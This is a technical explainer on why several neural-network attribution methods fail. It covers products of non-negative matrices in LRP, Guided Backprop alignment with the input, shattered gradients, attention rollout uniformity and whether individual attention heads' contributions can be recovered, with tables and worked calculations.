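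The table follows the cosine similarity between the two columns when a 2 × 2 matrix multiplies itself repeatedly.

| Matrix | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0.8 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.9997 |
| Rows (2, −1) and (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the columns are rescaled to length one, the difference between them after n factors of the non-negative matrix is 2/3ⁿ, which falls below 32-bit rounding error at n = 16. The matrix with a negative entry rotates vectors and lengthens them all by the same factor, so its columns stay orthogonal at any depth.

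The theorem's conditions are slightly too weak. The matrix with rows (½, ½, ½), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) satisfies them, but its powers converge to the matrix with rows (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which has rank two. The proof rescales the columns of the running product to length one at each step but doesn't account for the fact that some columns can shrink relative to others. This doesn't affect the z⁺ rule. The shares of each unit sum to one, so all columns have the same total, and the classical theory of stochastic matrices guarantees the result under the stated conditions.

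The columns of the product converge quickly when layers are wide. If the matrices are 512 wide and their entries are absolute values of random Gaussian numbers, each factor shrinks the relative difference between columns about 30-fold. In simulations with the layer sizes of an image classifier, Sixt and colleagues found that products of non-negative matrices converged to within floating-point error after seven factors.

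They also write that the gradient does not converge to rank one. That is too strong for infinite depth, since products of signed Gaussian matrices eventually converge to rank one too. But at width 512, the ratio between the product's two largest singular values grows by only about 0.1 per cent per layer in the long run. Training can concentrate a Jacobian much more than this, as the low effective ranks in Llama and OLMo show. Mixed signs therefore do not guarantee that the gradient varies freely with the output.

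### Tests on image classifiers

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on 200 images with two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. VGG-16 is a plain convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, and ResNet-50 has 50 layers and skip connections. In one test, they compared the saliency map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using an image similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The failing methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one picture, LRP with the z⁺ rule gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

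Another test, introduced by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last. It resembles the random-model tests of SAEs, except that a good method should give a different result once the weights are random. The failing methods' maps changed little even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers.

To measure convergence directly, Sixt and colleagues sent two random relevance vectors backwards from the last layer and computed their cosine similarity along the way.

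| Method | Treatment of signs | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop, LRP-α1β0 | z⁺ rule: ignores negative contributions | Yes, among the fastest |
| LRP-α2β1 | doubles positive shares, then subtracts negative ones | Yes |
| LRP-α5β4 | weights positive shares by 5 and negative ones by 4 | Weaker on VGG-16, with noisy maps |
| PatternAttribution | multiplies weights by estimated signal directions | Yes, more slowly |
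| Guided Backprop, Deconv, RectGrad | remove negative or small values on the way back | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | lets positive and negative relevance mix | No |
| LRP-z | keeps all signs | No |

In networks built from linear layers, ReLU and max-pooling, LRP-z equals the gradient multiplied by the input, so it behaves like a gradient method. DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference input, such as a blank image. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but a negative weight turns one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, the method converged. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because they left most of the method intact.

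A common compromise uses LRP-z in the final dense layers and a converging rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, changing the weights then changed the maps, but mostly by making some regions stronger and others weaker, while the fine detail stayed the same. Convolutions mix only nearby positions, so convergence can be nearly complete within each region while the balance between regions still depends on the output. The compromise did not help on ResNet-50, where the last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, so a few of them are enough to mix the whole image.

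This could also affect methods that explain hidden features. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer et al., 2023) describes a method that sends relevance back only through selected channels to show where a concept such as "fur" matters. If the layers below use the z⁺ rule, channels that are active in different places would still give different maps, but two channels active in the same place could highlight the same details even if they respond to different properties.

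*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a similar failure in its own method, SplitLRP, whose maps for VGG-16 barely responded to changes in the last three layers. The paper attributes this to exploding gradients caused by non-negative weight matrices. But gradient growth alone would only rescale a map. A more likely reason is that the gradients' directions converge, and non-negative matrices can cause both effects.

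### Alignment with the input

The theorem does not apply to Guided Backprop and RectGrad, because they choose which values to remove based on the relevance, which makes the backward pass nonlinear. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer an explanation that covers them too. They show that Guided Backprop, RectGrad and the z⁺ rule all discard terms that would lower the dot product between the backward signal and the layer's activations. The attribution map therefore comes to resemble the input.

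A random layer with one weight vector per unit shows how. A ReLU unit is active only if its weight vector points to the same side as the input x. Guided Backprop adds up the weight vectors of active units, with only positive coefficients. Their components at right angles to x tend to cancel, while those along x add up. If the relevance arriving at the units is pure Gaussian noise, the cosine similarity between the map and x is about

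1/√(1 + π²d/N)

for d input entries and N units. This is 0.71 for ten units per input entry and 0.95 for a hundred. The map looks like the input even though the signal from the output contains no information. An ordinary gradient keeps the negative coefficients as well, and the components along x then cancel too.

In VGG-16, Zheng and colleagues found that applying such rules to more layers made the attribution maps more similar to the input. The similarity was higher with random weights than with trained ones. The trained network's maps kept the outlines of objects but lost much of the background.

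Another experiment, presented as evidence against the rank-one account, set most weights in the top layers to zero instead of randomising them. In a linear layer, for example, it kept only 0.25 per cent of the input neurons. The attribution maps then lost much of their content. This result does not contradict the theorem of Sixt and colleagues, because setting most weights to zero can produce zero or orthogonal columns, which they explicitly exclude.

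The two accounts are compatible for the z⁺ rule. Convergence to rank one explains why the maps for all classes are alike, and alignment helps explain why the common map resembles the image. Zheng and colleagues also interpret the maps as the input information that the model uses in its decision, but their own results make this doubtful. A random network's maps resemble the input even more closely, and a map that is the same for every class cannot show why the model chose one class over another.

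### Shattered gradients

Ordinary gradients avoid this convergence but can vary erratically between nearby inputs. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) fed 256 evenly spaced numbers into random ReLU networks and plotted the gradient at each. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, with almost no correlation between neighboring inputs.

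The calculation assumes that half the units in each layer are active for any given input and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. With the standard weight variance of 2/d, each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by 2 × ½ = 1 and the covariance between the gradients at the two inputs by 2 × ¼ = ½, so their correlation halves. A skip connection adds 1 to both factors, making them 2 and 1½, so the correlation falls only to three quarters of its previous value at each layer.

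| Network with L layers | Correlation | L = 10 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | (1/2)^L | 0.001 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Skip connections | (3/4)^L | 0.056 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Skip connections, with branches supplying 1/L of the squared signal | (1 − 1/(2L))^L | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Skip connections alone only slow the exponential decay of the correlation. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations over a batch of inputs, slows the decay to roughly 1/√L. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that a 100-layer residual network keeps a correlation of 0.7 if its branches are scaled by 0.1, but only 0.1 if they are scaled by 1. As with rank collapse, small branches preserve structure because each layer changes its input less.

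The assumption about active units does not hold in a plain ReLU network without normalisation. As the correlation map shows, inputs to such a network grow more alike with depth, so more units are active for both. Each layer multiplies the correlation between two inputs' gradients by 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the inputs at that layer. For inputs that start orthogonal, the correlation is 0.034 after 10 layers and about 0.001 after 50. The networks that Balduzzi and colleagues plotted at greater depth had centred or batch-normalised activations, which keep inputs apart. Depth therefore produces shattering to this degree only in networks where different inputs stay different.

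A shattered gradient is still the correct derivative at the input where it is computed, but it is a fragile explanation because a tiny change to the image could give an unrelated map. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input, which can recover the part those gradients have in common. If the gradients of different copies have correlation ρ, the common part is as large as the remaining noise after averaging about 1/ρ copies.

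It is uncertain how far this applies to trained networks, because Balduzzi and colleagues analysed networks at initialisation and expected shattering to decrease during training. They also found the same contrast on real images. In a 50-layer convolutional network without skip connections, the gradients of different images lost their visible structure, while the gradients in a residual network of the same depth kept it.

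### Attention rollout and tests on transformers

Attention rollout, a popular way to summarise a transformer's attention, is also a product of non-negative matrices. It averages each layer's attention matrix A over heads, mixes it equally with the identity matrix to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the layers:

R = ½(I + A_L) ⋯ ½(I + A₁)

Each row of R sums to one and is meant to show how much each input token contributed to one final token. The formula doesn't use any output score, so, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, rollout in an image classifier gives the same result whichever class has the highest score. If R approaches rank one, the result also becomes nearly the same for every final token.

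*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) measures this with the Dobrushin coefficient κ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two most dissimilar rows. κ is zero if all rows are the same and one if two rows have no overlap. The paper proves that the sum of absolute differences between any row and the average row is at most 2κ. In transformers trained to predict a person's age from blood measurements and similar data, κ fell with depth.

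Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, computed κ for three sizes of DINOv2, a family of image transformers. For rollouts averaged over 512 images, κ was 0.093 in the small model, 0.075 in the medium one and 0.0022 in the large one, which has 24 layers. The large model's average rollout therefore assigns nearly the same sources to every part of an image, although rollouts for single images may be less uniform, because averaging cannot raise κ. Yet the model's features work well for labelling individual pixels and estimating depth, so the model must treat the parts differently. The uniformity therefore comes from the rollout method, which omits the value matrices, feed-forward layers and normalisation and fixes the weight of the skip connection at one half, rather than from the network's representations.

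In language models, attention sinks could make rollout even more misleading. If every token gives 90 per cent of its attention to the first token, each layer of the rollout leaves 55 per cent of the remaining weight on other tokens. After 12 layers, the first token receives over 99.9 per cent of the credit, even though heads typically take almost nothing from a sink.

*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) uses this kind of convergence deliberately. It applies one attention matrix repeatedly until the result no longer depends on the starting token, and treats the limit as a score of each token's overall importance. These scores are a reasonable summary of a head, but they cannot explain a particular output.

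Randomisation tests on vision transformers give mixed results, partly because the results depend on how one compares the explanation maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared explanations of 28 images before and after randomising all the weights. "Top-patch overlap" is the share of the most relevant tenth of image patches that stayed the same, with about 0.10 expected by chance.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-patch overlap |
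|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.00 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The order of the patches changed almost entirely for rollout with gradients, although cosine similarity makes the method seem completely unaffected by the weights. Its maps are probably so smooth that a shared constant dominates the cosine, as a shared component does for anisotropic token vectors. Subtracting each map's mean before computing the cosine would avoid this.

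Some attribution methods for vision transformers produce maps that depend on the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) and *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) both report maps that change substantially as the weights are randomised step by step. This rules out complete insensitivity to the weights, but a map can depend on them and still be a poor explanation.

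### Recovering the contributions of individual heads

Attributing an output to attention heads is difficult for a different reason, which is that a transformer adds the heads' contributions together before later layers receive them. Cirrincione argues that this makes the individual contributions unrecoverable. BERT-base has 12 heads per layer, and each outputs 64 numbers per token. Isolating one head's contribution to the sum would require knowing those of the other 11, or 11 × 64 = 704 numbers. Cirrincione calls these 704 ambiguous degrees of freedom per token and layer, and states that no linear map can recover a single head's contribution from the sum.

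Someone who knows the weights can generally recover each head's output from the sum. Suppose two heads each output one number, and the output matrix writes the first along (1, 0) and the second along (1, 1). If the sum is (5, 2), the second head must have contributed (2, 2) and the first (3, 0). Cirrincione's formula wrongly gives one ambiguous degree of freedom here. The same applies to BERT-base, where the 12 heads produce 768 numbers and the sum also has 768 entries. Unless the output matrix is singular, multiplying the sum by the matrix's inverse returns the outputs of all the heads. The figure of 704 comes from counting the unknowns but not the equations that the observed sum provides.

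Cirrincione concedes that the combined map is generically invertible when the number of heads times their width equals the model's width, but still claims that one cannot assign the recovered parts to particular heads without keeping the heads' outputs or fixing a convention. The output matrix already provides such a convention, since each block of 64 rows belongs to a known head. Cirrincione also changed the coordinates inside each head, compensated in the output matrix, and found the sum unchanged up to rounding error. This change leaves every head's contribution to the sum unchanged too, so the experiment does not show that the contributions are ambiguous.

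The inversion is ambiguous if the heads together have more dimensions than the model, or if their output directions are linearly dependent. If the directions overlap strongly but remain linearly independent, the inversion is sensitive to rounding errors. Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that trained heads write to overlapping subspaces. The problem is greater for a method that reads only the residual stream after several layers, where the contributions of many heads and feed-forward layers share the same 768 entries.

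An analyst can avoid all of this by recording each head's output before the sum, since the model computes it anyway. The limit applies only to methods that use the summed output, such as a probe or an SAE trained on it. With the recorded outputs, gradient attribution gives each head a definite share of the credit. If g is the gradient of an output score with respect to the sum, and uₕ is head h's contribution, then the head's share is g·uₕ, and the shares add up to the dot product of g and the sum. As with any gradient method, a share predicts the effect of removing the head only if the later layers are nearly linear over that change.
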